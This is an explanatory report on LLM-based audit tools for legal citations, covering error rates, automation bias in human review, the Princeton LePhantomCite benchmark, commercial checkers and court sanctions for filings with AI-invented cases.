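# AI Audit Tools in Legal and Consumer Settings: Errors, Human Review and Disclaimers

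## What audit tools do and how their reviewers can fail

An audit tool is software that checks a document, a claim or a decision against a standard and reports suspected faults. Many of the newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces and classifies language, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. For example, a legal brief might cite "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338". This refers to page 1338 in volume 15 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the US courts of appeals. A case does appear there, but it is *Cinel v. Connick*. An audit tool can look up the reference, compare the two names and report the mismatch. This report is called a flag, which means that the item may be faulty but no person has confirmed it yet.

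The false name comes from the test set in Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a Princeton study that planted faults in excerpts from real appellate briefs. In legal and consumer settings, people can lose a case, money or their reputation because of a mistake. Liu and colleagues identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and courts have responded with sanctions and dismissals.

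### From document to flag

Most of these tools follow roughly the same steps. The software splits the document into items it can check one at a time, such as citations, contract clauses or factual claims. It then retrieves sources for each item, and an LLM checks the item against them. The tool shows each flag with the evidence for it, and the flag becomes a finding only when a responsible person has confirmed the fault against the source. Lawyers and regulators call this human oversight, meaning that a person can check, correct or overrule the output before it takes effect.

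In the Princeton system, the LLM extracts every case citation, along with any quotation and the legal proposition the case is cited to support. It records each of these as correct, hallucinated or pending. (A hallucination is invented or unsupported content that an LLM presents as fact or as a source's words.) The LLM then chooses an action, such as searching a legal database or the web, and updates the record. It does this up to 30 times per excerpt.

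Automated fact-checking has the same basic structure. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) traces it to an early three-step framework of identifying the claim, retrieving evidence and generating a verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry to a research competition, describes a longer pipeline that also looks for earlier fact-checks of the same claim and ends with a written explanation. The entrants gave their model the professional fact-checker's verdict and had it write an explanation leading to that verdict. This is a sensible way to keep the article and the verdict consistent, but a fluent explanation may not show how anyone reached the verdict, which matters for a reviewer who takes the explanation as evidence.

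Errors can enter at each stage. If the software fails to extract a citation, no later stage will check it. The model can also misinterpret a search that finds nothing. CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, lacks many real cases, but Liu and colleagues found that weaker models treated a missing record as a sign that the case was invented. The tool can also reach its step limit while an item is still pending. That unchecked item would look the same as a sound one on a screen that shows only flags.

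LLM checkers seem to be especially weak at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested LLMs as checkers of AI-written clinical notes and tried five families of remedies for this weakness, but none restored usable detection. The result may not carry over to legal and consumer documents, though contracts and adverts can also mislead by what they leave out.

### Counting the errors

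A tool can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a sound item that the tool flags, and a false negative is a faulty item that it lets pass. Two ratios describe how often it gets things right:

- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: correct flags divided by all flags.
- Recall is the share of faulty items that the tool flags: correct flags divided by all faulty items.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The score is useful for ranking systems but does not show which of the two errors a system makes.

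Neither ratio makes much sense without the base rate, the share of items that are faulty before any check. In an invented example, a set of filings contains 1,000 citations, of which 20 are false, so the base rate is 2%. A tool with a recall of 85% flags 17 of the false citations and misses 3. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound citations, or 49. The reviewer therefore receives 66 flags, of which only 17 are right. That is a precision of 26%, even though the tool is wrong about only one sound citation in twenty.

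The recall in the example is realistic, since the best system in the Princeton benchmark reached 84.4%, but the 5% is made up. The base rate would change the result most. If a quarter of the citations were false, the same tool would have a precision of 85%. This is a reason to be careful with published scores. Liu and colleagues planted faults in half of their brief excerpts and note that this does not reflect the real rate. When they asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents, the share of hallucinated citations ranged from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for an early GPT-4o, and was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. On drafts from those three models, the tool in the example would have a precision of about 85%, 17% and 54%, respectively.

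A tool with low precision can still be useful. In the example, the reviewer can look up 66 citations instead of 1,000 and still come across 17 of the 20 faults. But the 934 unflagged citations contain the other 3, and a reviewer who has checked dozens of flagged citations that turned out to be sound may stop taking flags seriously. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that human-factors researchers call this disuse and list false alarms as a frequent cause. The opposite problem is misuse, or relying on the tool too much.

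### Automation bias

Human reviewers are meant to catch the software's mistakes, but how well they do so depends on whether they still check once it has given an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's mistakes, which psychologists call errors of commission, and to overlook problems it fails to flag, which they call errors of omission. With a citation checker, an error of commission is removing a valid citation because the tool flagged it, and an error of omission is filing a false one because the tool did not flag it.

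People who rely on an automated aid can miss its errors, as an experiment that predates LLMs clearly showed. For *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could err and that their gauges and map, which were always on the screen, were accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

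When asked afterwards, the students estimated the aid's reliability in announcing events at about 81%, below the actual 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they handed part of the job to the aid without believing it was perfect.

A more recent philosophical article, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person never consults easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. A lawyer who does not open the cited case shows the weak form. A link to the source can help someone who has not looked at it, but does little for someone who has read it and still deferred to the machine.

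Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a tool's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were staged, and after a run of ten correct ones, 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to daily practice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and found that simple practice did not remove it.

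Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people suggested values for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. People accepted more wrong values when they had to supply a correction for each one they rejected. Bonus payments had no consistent effect. Attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and people who were sceptical of AI did best. An audit tool that requires a written reason for dismissing a flag, but not for accepting one, would probably also lead reviewers to accept more wrong flags.

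The most useful experiment on an actual LLM audit tool comes from software development. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs containing planted faults, in some sessions starting from a review written by GPT-4. The GPT-4 reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Their final reviews in these sessions identified a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as in the sessions without help. They also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on.

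That result is odd, because if the developers had kept GPT-4's 42% and found half of the remaining faults themselves, they would have reached about 71%. Some of the gap may exist because the faults GPT-4 missed are also harder for people to find. But the developers' concentration on flagged lines looks like omission error. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would presumably find more of the faults, though we still would not know whether people would search any harder for faults it did not list.

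Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), reviewing the psychology for a legal audience, argue that legal systems rely on human decisions to ensure fairness and quality, and that this reliance is unjustified when automation bias affects those decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, disagrees and cites their article as an example of fears that the evidence should ease. It finds that studies of judges who use risk-assessment scores do not suggest over-reliance. The first field trial with random assignment, covering 1,891 cases, found that the scores had no effect.

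I would not dismiss either side on this evidence, partly because they are discussing somewhat different tasks. A judge deciding on release already has a view of the defendant and can ignore a score. Someone checking 300 citations has no prior view of most of them and can tell those apart only by whether the tool flagged them. This fits with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a collaboration with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, is closer to audit work than the risk scores are.

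### When a tool makes matters worse

A person using a tool with decent recall can still miss more faults than a person working alone, depending on how much less they check the parts the tool doesn't flag. The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative.

Suppose that reviewers working alone miss 20% of faults. With a tool, they accept every correct flag but miss 60% of the faults it does not flag. If the tool misses 15% of faults, the share left undetected is 60% of 15%, or 9%, which is less than half of what reviewers miss alone. If the tool misses 40%, the undetected share rises to 24%, which is worse than using no tool, even though the tool catches most faults.

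Let *u* be the share of faults that reviewers miss unaided, *m* the share that the tool misses, and *s* the share of the tool's missed faults that reviewers also miss. The tool reduces undetected faults only if *m* × *s* is smaller than *u*, or *m* is smaller than *u* ÷ *s*. With the numbers above, *u* ÷ *s* is one third, so the tool needs a recall of more than 67%. If reviewers searched unflagged material as hard as they do when unaided, *s* would equal *u* and any tool that caught any faults would help.

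The assumption that reviewers accept every correct flag is optimistic. If they wrongly dismissed one correct flag in ten, the tool that misses 15% would leave 17.5% of faults undetected instead of 9% and lose most of its advantage. That mistake is easy to make when only 26% of flags are correct. The rule also leaves out the harm from false positives that reviewers accept, such as a sound citation struck from a brief.

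In the study by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4 missed 58% of the planted faults, and developers did neither better nor worse with it. Skitka's students gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it, because the aid was right most of the time and helped more on those events than it hurt on the rest. A tool can more easily improve on unaided review when that review is poor. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to an experiment by Biro and colleagues cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. If reviewers miss 70% of faults on their own, a tool that flags more than 30% of them helps even if reviewers check only what it flags, provided they accept the correct flags.

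Telling people to be careful has a weak record of preventing these errors. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a partner, printing "Verify" next to each instruction from the aid, and telling people during training that they must verify. None of these reduced omission or commission errors. Training that explained the two errors by name reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not omission errors. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" is misleading because it makes training and new procedures seem like the natural remedy, when other mechanisms may be causing the mistakes.

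Changing the task looks more promising. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise. So a flag that opens the cited page at the disputed passage should help reviewers more than a paragraph of reasoning. In the same research, people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its answer. Tufano and colleagues likewise recommend reviewing code before running the tool. In the illustration above, if reviewers miss 20% of faults and the tool then misses 40% of those, 8% would go undetected. This assumes that the two sets of misses are independent and that reviewers are no less careful because they know the tool will follow. But reviewing first saves no time, and offices often buy the tool to save time.

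## Checking citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known public count of court cases involving AI-invented material. The legal-software vendor Vaquill checked it on 12 October 2026 and found 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. Charlotin includes a case if the court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. He leaves out cases where someone only alleged this, with some exceptions he describes as judgement calls.

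The true number of faulty filings is almost certainly much higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on a blog run mostly by law professors, gives three reasons: nobody spots many hallucinations, judges do not mention many of those they do spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases. The entries also depend partly on volunteers, and The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cautions that a crowd-sourced list cannot be definitive.

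The total can only go up, so it is a poor guide to the trend. It has roughly tripled since Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 in late December. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, described the number of people submitting such filings as steadily growing. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research that found the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Delays in finding recent decisions could explain part of that fall.

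Charlotin also builds a citation checker, PelAIkan. According to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), PelAIkan checks three documents a month for free and more on paid plans. He therefore has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. This is less of a concern because each database entry names a court decision that readers can look up.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors from the database. LawDistrict classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. An invented case is easier to notice than a misdescribed one, so misrepresentations probably make up a larger share of the errors filed than of those recorded.

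### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, LePhantomCite, around five kinds of error they found in real filings. In legal writing, a holding is what a court decided on a point of law, and a pincite is the specific page a lawyer cites for a quotation or holding.

- A non-existent citation refers to a case that appears nowhere. In a Canadian trademark dispute in Charlotin's database, one side relied on a decision called "Hennes & Mauritz AB v M & S Meat Shops Inc", which does not exist.
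- A case name mismatch attaches the wrong name to a real reference, as with "Boone v. Vinson" in the previous section.
- An incorrect pincite gives the wrong page of the right case. One altered excerpt cites page 1224 of an opinion about parole commissioners in Washington, D.C., when the supporting passage is on a later page.
- A verbatim misquote changes the court's words. One brief quoted "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" where the court had written "jurisdiction of all civil proceedings".
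- A content misrepresentation cites a real case for something it does not support. The excerpt about parole commissioners also says that people can sue them for civil rights violations when they act under the Eighth Amendment. The original brief had named the D.C. Revitalization Act.

A database lookup can catch the first two kinds of error. For the other three, the checker needs the text of the opinion.

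To make the test set, Liu and colleagues downloaded 323 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. The briefs predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so any hallucinations in the test would be ones the researchers had added. They dropped briefs with more than 200 citations and altered a random number of citations in 80% of the rest. They created non-existent citations by combining the name of a made-up law report with random volume and page numbers, and mismatches by swapping in the name or reference of another real case. They also moved pincites to an earlier page of the same opinion and had an LLM, Qwen3-32B, rewrite quotations and holdings. A second expert reviewed 40 of the rewritten holdings and agreed with 95% of the labels.

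If a brief cited the same case several times, the researchers used the same invented reference or name each time, so that inconsistencies would not reveal the error. They then split the briefs into passages and sampled 1,000 that contained at least one citation. The other 300 items came from an older collection of LLM answers about case holdings, which the team checked by hand on Westlaw.

The invented citations are probably too easy to detect. A checker can reject a citation to a nonexistent law report without searching for the case, but fabricated citations in real filings often look normal. In *Berry v. Stewart*, a Kansas case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer cited "Hogan v. Allstate Insurance Co." with a plausible Westlaw number. The judge found that the Westlaw number returned no case, that the docket number had too few digits, and that no judge in the district had the initials in the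 docket number.

The benchmark also does not test whether a tool would catch something like *Hogan*. Liu and colleagues did not alter citations missing from the free database CourtListener, and most of those carry Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A normal-looking Westlaw reference missing from CourtListener is therefore practically always sound in this test, and a tool that trusted every such reference would score better than it should.

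### How the agent searches

The checker is an agent, meaning an LLM that chooses its own next step. It can search CourtListener and the web, fetch an opinion, search within it, read selected lines, take notes, or stop to reason.

For example, one excerpt cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by a Westlaw number that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 left the citation as pending, searched the web and found a federal court document that quoted the same number. It then marked the citation as correct, even though a Google Scholar search had found nothing.

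These searches helped GPT-5 find 84.4% of the planted faults, compared with 58.2% without tools. Its precision also rose slightly, from 36.9% to 40.8%. An LLM's memory of case law is a weak basis for checking citations. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 20 models, without access to any database, on about 24,000 items made from 1,000 US opinions. Even the strongest model scored below 7 out of 100 at recalling or completing the right citation.

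Better models also spend a larger share of their actions searching inside opinions they have already fetched. That share was 37% for GPT-5 and 15% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

GPT-5 still wasted many steps. When a lookup failed, it often repeated the same query instead of concluding that the citation was false, and it made at least one duplicate lookup in about 40% of excerpts. More than a third of its misses happened because it reached the 30-step limit. Another 31% came from basic unreliability, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. These problems would presumably be worse on a full brief, because the excerpts contain a median of two citations and the longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000.

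### What the scores mean

The table gives results for three of the six systems that Liu and colleagues tested with search tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, ran the model Opus 4.8. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran in the Princeton framework.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all errors | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
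| Recall, non-existent citations | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Recall, case name mismatches | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Recall, incorrect pincites | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Recall, verbatim misquotes | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Recall, content misrepresentations | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

The published percentages imply a little over 300 planted faults in the 390 test excerpts. On that basis, GPT-5 raised nearly 400 false flags, or about one per excerpt, and Claude Code raised about 60. GPT-5 found roughly 70 more faults than Claude Code, but raised nearly five extra false flags for each one. A lawyer checking a brief before filing might accept that, since looking up five sound citations takes less time than dealing with a sanction. A court clerk screening thousands of filings might prefer Claude Code. The comparison does not show which model is better at the task, because the two systems differ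 in both the model and the software around it.

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that all models struggle with subtle errors. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's score of 95.2% on misquotes, even allowing for a margin of about six points. The high score is not very surprising, because checking a quotation is mostly a text search once an agent has the opinion. The claim fits the weaker models better, two of which found fewer than half of the misquotes. They also conclude that content misrepresentation is the hardest type of error for all systems, but five of the six did worse on pincites.

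The pincite results are hard to interpret. In their earlier post, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5's recall on pincites was 18.2% and blamed missing page numbers in free databases, not the model. The October version of the paper reports 52.8%. If both figures are right, missing pages cannot be the whole explanation. An agent could also raise its recall by flagging every page it could not confirm, but the agents did not label their flags by type, so it is impossible to tell how often this happened. Claude Code, with 3.6% recall, seems to have rarely flagged pages it could not confirm. A lawyer who used it would have to check page numbers almost as carefully as without it.

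Real filings have a different mix of faults from the benchmark, where only 14% are non-existent citations. If the benchmark had the mix in LawDistrict's analysis, recall would be about 95% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Code. Both figures are probably too high, because the benchmark's invented citations are easy to detect and courts never record many subtle errors.

Precision would be lower in practice, where faults are rarer. Planting faults in half of the brief excerpts allows a fairly small test to measure recall. If only 2% of the 390 excerpts had been faulty, about eight would have contained errors, too few to compare five types of error. But if faults were ten times rarer and the tools raised the same number of false flags, GPT-5's precision would drop from 41% to about 6%, and Claude Code's from 76% to about 24%.

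The researchers reviewed GPT-5's apparent false positives and found more than ten real mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. In *Abbey v. United States*, a brief cited volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. This is good evidence that the tools are useful on documents written without AI. The researchers corrected the labels for these mistakes, which may favour GPT-5 slightly, because a human error that only another system flagged would still count as a false positive for that system.

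### Cases missing from free databases

US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service holds all of them. About 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected were missing from CourtListener. The test set includes 132 such citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the content of the opinion instead of the Westlaw number. This avoids many false flags but leaves the number unchecked.

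The totals suggest that missing cases alone account for only a small share of the weaker models' false positives, although Liu and colleagues attribute a substantial share to limited access in general. Gemini raised roughly 1,000 false flags, and fewer than a tenth of them were for the 87 citations to missing cases that it wrongly flagged. The share is similar for GPT-5. It could be higher if the agents also flagged quotations and holdings from those cases, and missing page numbers would have caused some more false flags. Even with free access to every opinion, many false flags would probably remain, because the models also misjudge text they can read.

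A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can look up a citation flagged by an audit tool and clear it in about a minute. Someone without a subscription may have no way to find out whether the case exists. Commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query, and PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges by the page. A person who can't check the citation may lose a sound argument by deleting it and risks a sanction by keeping it.

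LawDistrict found that self-represented litigants accounted for 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who says that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and that it is no wonder people depend on free or cheap AI tools. People without lawyers are also the least able to check what these tools produce. Liu and colleagues worry that the threat of sanctions will eventually make them stop using AI, while lawyers with good databases continue to use it.

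How easily a citation can be checked is partly a policy choice. In Canada, the non-profit database CanLII gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". A US court could not reasonably say the same. However, CanLII does not allow automated searches, so a free checker like Princeton's could not use it either.

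A cheaper measure would be to improve the instructions that US courts give to people without lawyers. Liu and colleagues report that these instructions do not mention AI, hallucinations or the possible penalties, and propose adding all three, along with tools for checking citations. This would help with invented cases, but a person with no legal training would still struggle to judge whether a real case supports their argument.

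### Checkers already in use

Many commercial products divide the work as the Princeton taxonomy does. They first look up the citation in a database, and some then use a language model to judge what the case says. This order is sensible because anyone can repeat a lookup and get the same answer, and the model is used only for questions that need judgement.

The Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, offers only the first step. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup page for single citations and a service for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the database. Neither checks whether a case supports the point, which Hicks says takes a careful read. She also lists the problem of a real case that a later court has overturned, which none of the five Princeton categories covers.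 Lawyers check for this with a citator, a tool that tracks how later decisions treat a case. The established ones require a subscription, and the Free Law Project is still building a free version.

Georgia Tech's free tool, Mellea-LRC, extracts a document's citations, checks that each one is authentic and then checks whether it supports the document's content. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports a trial on 26 court filings, which took about eight minutes per document. The university's announcement calls the tool accurate but gives no precision or recall. All 26 filings contained falsified citations, so the trial would not show how the tool performs on a filing with no errors.

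BriefCatch, a legal writing software company, uses a similar design in RealityCheck. The software compares case names, volumes and courts with legal databases, then uses AI models to assess quotations and holdings. BriefCatch (2026) says that in the brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*, RealityCheck found every citation error the Fifth Circuit appeals court listed in its opinion, plus seven the court did not mention. This is a vendor's claim about a single brief already known to be faulty. In its announcement, BriefCatch does not say how many sound citations the software flagged, or whether anyone outside the company confirmed the other seven errors.

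Some companies advertise that their citation checkers do not use generative AI. Clearbrief scores each citation by how closely the source matches the lawyer's sentence, and flags low scores. LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report to Give Law Firm Partners an Audit* (2025) explains that the tool cannot introduce hallucinations of its own because it does not generate text. That is true, but the score can still be wrong, because a sentence can reverse a holding while repeating nearly all of the opinion's words, or paraphrase it accurately while repeating few of them.

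Other products check only whether the cited cases exist. One is CiteSentinel, which starts at $19.99 per document, though the company is working on a way to check whether cases support the argument. In The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings, new tech tools aim to keep*, CiteSentinel co-founder Brent Britton recalls asking lawyers about the idea. Almost all said they did not need it for their own briefs but would use it on their opponents'. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI compares citations with public databases such as CourtListener and colour-codes them as valid or invalid. If it marks a citation as invalid because the databases have no record of it, it will make the same mistake as the weaker models in the Princeton study.

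Buyers have very little evidence to help them choose between these products. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations*, a guide for lawyers, compares seven citation checkers by design and price and suggests that firms may need to ask about accuracy, but it gives no accuracy figures. There appears to be no published independent test of any of them. The closest precedent concerns legal research tools, which answer questions instead of checking documents. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, had promoted theirs as a remedy for hallucinations. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that the tools made fewer errors than general models like GPT-4 but still hallucinated in at least one query in six. Charlotin has since compared vendors' past and present marketing, and beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises his view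 that most overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

LePhantomCite could fill some of this gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use it to audit products before buying them. An agency that did so would want to add fabricated Westlaw references like *Hogan* and many entirely sound briefs.

### Screening by courts

BriefCatch says it is making RealityCheck available to its federal and state court clients. It does not name any court that uses the tool, and no court appears to have published results from such a tool. Liu and colleagues propose that courts screen documents at or before filing, so that clerks can spend less time tracking down false citations and more time helping people without lawyers.

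Filers can correct a document that is flagged before filing, but they may be penalized if it is flagged afterwards. Faults would be much rarer across all filings than in the benchmark, so most flags would probably be false. A court that automatically rejected flagged documents would turn away many sound ones, including those that cite real but obscure cases. If a clerk with full database access checked each flag first, the burden of false positives would fall mainly on the court, which can bear it more easily than a person without a lawyer.

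Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, instead proposes requiring people to submit copies of the cases they cite with their briefs, so that software could compare the two on arrival. The software could then check quotations and holdings even when its own database lacks the case. It would still need a way to confirm that the attached opinion is genuine, since an LLM can fabricate opinions as well as citations. The rule would also be hardest on people who found a real case through a chatbot or a secondary source and cannot afford the database that holds the full text.

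## Lawyers who let one AI check another

Some lawyers try to catch false citations by having a second AI program check what the first one wrote. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark dispute in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases in a defendant's brief did not exist. The defendant's lawyer, Steven Feldman, testified that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits.

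### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

The two Flycatcher companies had sued more than a dozen businesses and individuals. Feldman represented one defendant, Affable Avenue, and in June 2025 he asked the court to dismiss the claims. Two days later, Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of errors in the brief. At least 13 of the cases it cited did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the quotations attributed to them.

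MacMull gave Feldman a day to withdraw the brief and tell the court. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a new draft, then falsely claimed that he had already told the court. MacMull wrote to the judge himself.

Feldman described his research under oath that August. He no longer had Casetext, a legal research service, and thought its replacement was too expensive. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he did not have time to go. He found cases through Google and vLex, a research platform with some AI features. He then ran some of his arguments through vLex, and ran the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI and then through AI once more. He had already told MacMull that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations.

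Feldman suggested that the automated checks had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla found this incoherent and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations. The only evidence for the three rounds of review is the word of a witness she mostly disbelieved, and nobody established what he asked the programs to do, so the case is poor evidence of how well vLex or Paxton AI detects fake citations. It is much better evidence of what the law requires, because Failla held that Feldman would have broken the rules even if his whole account were true, since he had submitted cases without reading them.

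Feldman's later filings contained more errors. When Failla ordered him to explain himself, he replied with a passage about the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and a false quotation from *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision about lawyers who had filed cases invented by ChatGPT. The quoted words came from an online article about *Mata*. Feldman said he had used NotebookLM, another AI tool, to confirm that his text matched his information. While the court was still considering sanctions, he submitted another brief citing a non-existent *Himmelstein* decision. The real *Himmelstein* case he needed was in several earlier filings, including one of his own.

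The court entered the default judgment in significant part because Feldman kept filing false citations after repeated warnings. A lawyer who relied on an AI checker once and then admitted it would probably receive a much lighter sanction. But a client is bound by its lawyer's actions, so Affable lost its defence because of Feldman's errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that Affable's remedy now is presumably a malpractice suit.

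On 9 October 2026 Failla also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), she accepted an hourly rate of $575 and then cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practises alone and has limited means. That works out to about 73 hours spent investigating the filings and seeking payment. Feldman argued that the work was unnecessary, but Failla disagreed because courts depend on lawyers to report their opponents' false citations.

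### Cases in California and Louisiana

Lawyer Amir Mostafavi used ChatGPT to improve his briefs in *Noland v. Land* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case. Mixon, the managing attorney of the court's district, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that Mostafavi then ran the opening brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok to catch errors. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in that brief were fabricated.

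Mixon concludes that AI cannot verify AI and that the four platforms amplified each other's fabrications. But the other three may have missed ChatGPT's fabrications without adding to them, since the number left in the final brief does not show how many there were before the checks. His claim that AI cannot verify AI is also too broad, because the best agent in the Princeton benchmark found most of the planted faults when it could search for the cited opinions.

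The court fined Mostafavi $10,000. AM 1380 The Answer's *CA court hits lawyer with $10K fine for AI citations, issues warning* reports that the judges accepted that he had not acted intentionally and was remorseful. They rejected his argument that he had not known AI could fabricate legal authority, according to a case summary by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors.

They also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not spotted the fakes. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a wider pattern of judges admonishing lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's false citations. Together with the award to MacMull, these decisions give lawyers a financial reason to check the other side's citations. Such checks help courts, but they come too late for a client whose own lawyer has already filed the brief.

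In the Louisiana case, the Straits Times reports, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that the lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. On 18 May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion.

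Correcting a false quotation requires the text of the court's opinion. Without it, a model can only replace one plausible passage with another. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research finding that, without outside feedback, models generally fail to correct their own reasoning and may make it worse.

### Why a second model is not an independent check

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of fake citations. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the fakes get past both. But if the second checker misses 80% of the fakes that the first one missed, 16% get past both, so the second check lowers the miss rate only from 20% to 16%. The value of a second checker, like that of a human reviewer, depends on how many of the first checker's misses it catches.

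If three independent checks had each missed 40% of the fake citations in *Flycatcher*, about 6% would have passed all three. For 14 to get through, the draft would have needed almost 220 fake citations, more than three times the number of cases in the brief. So if Feldman did run three checks, either they missed nearly every fake, they tended to miss the same ones, or he did not act on what they found.

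Different AI tools will probably miss some of the same errors. A chatbot with no access to case law can judge a citation only by whether it looks right, and a fabricated one usually does. Charlotin told AFP that legal citations always follow the same format, which makes them easy for an AI to imitate. Models from different companies have presumably learned that format from much of the same text. Tools that search the same incomplete database will also fail to find the same cases.

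An independent check therefore has to use the source itself. Even the model that wrote the brief would check it better with the cited opinion open than a different model would without it.

### Tests of LLMs as reviewers

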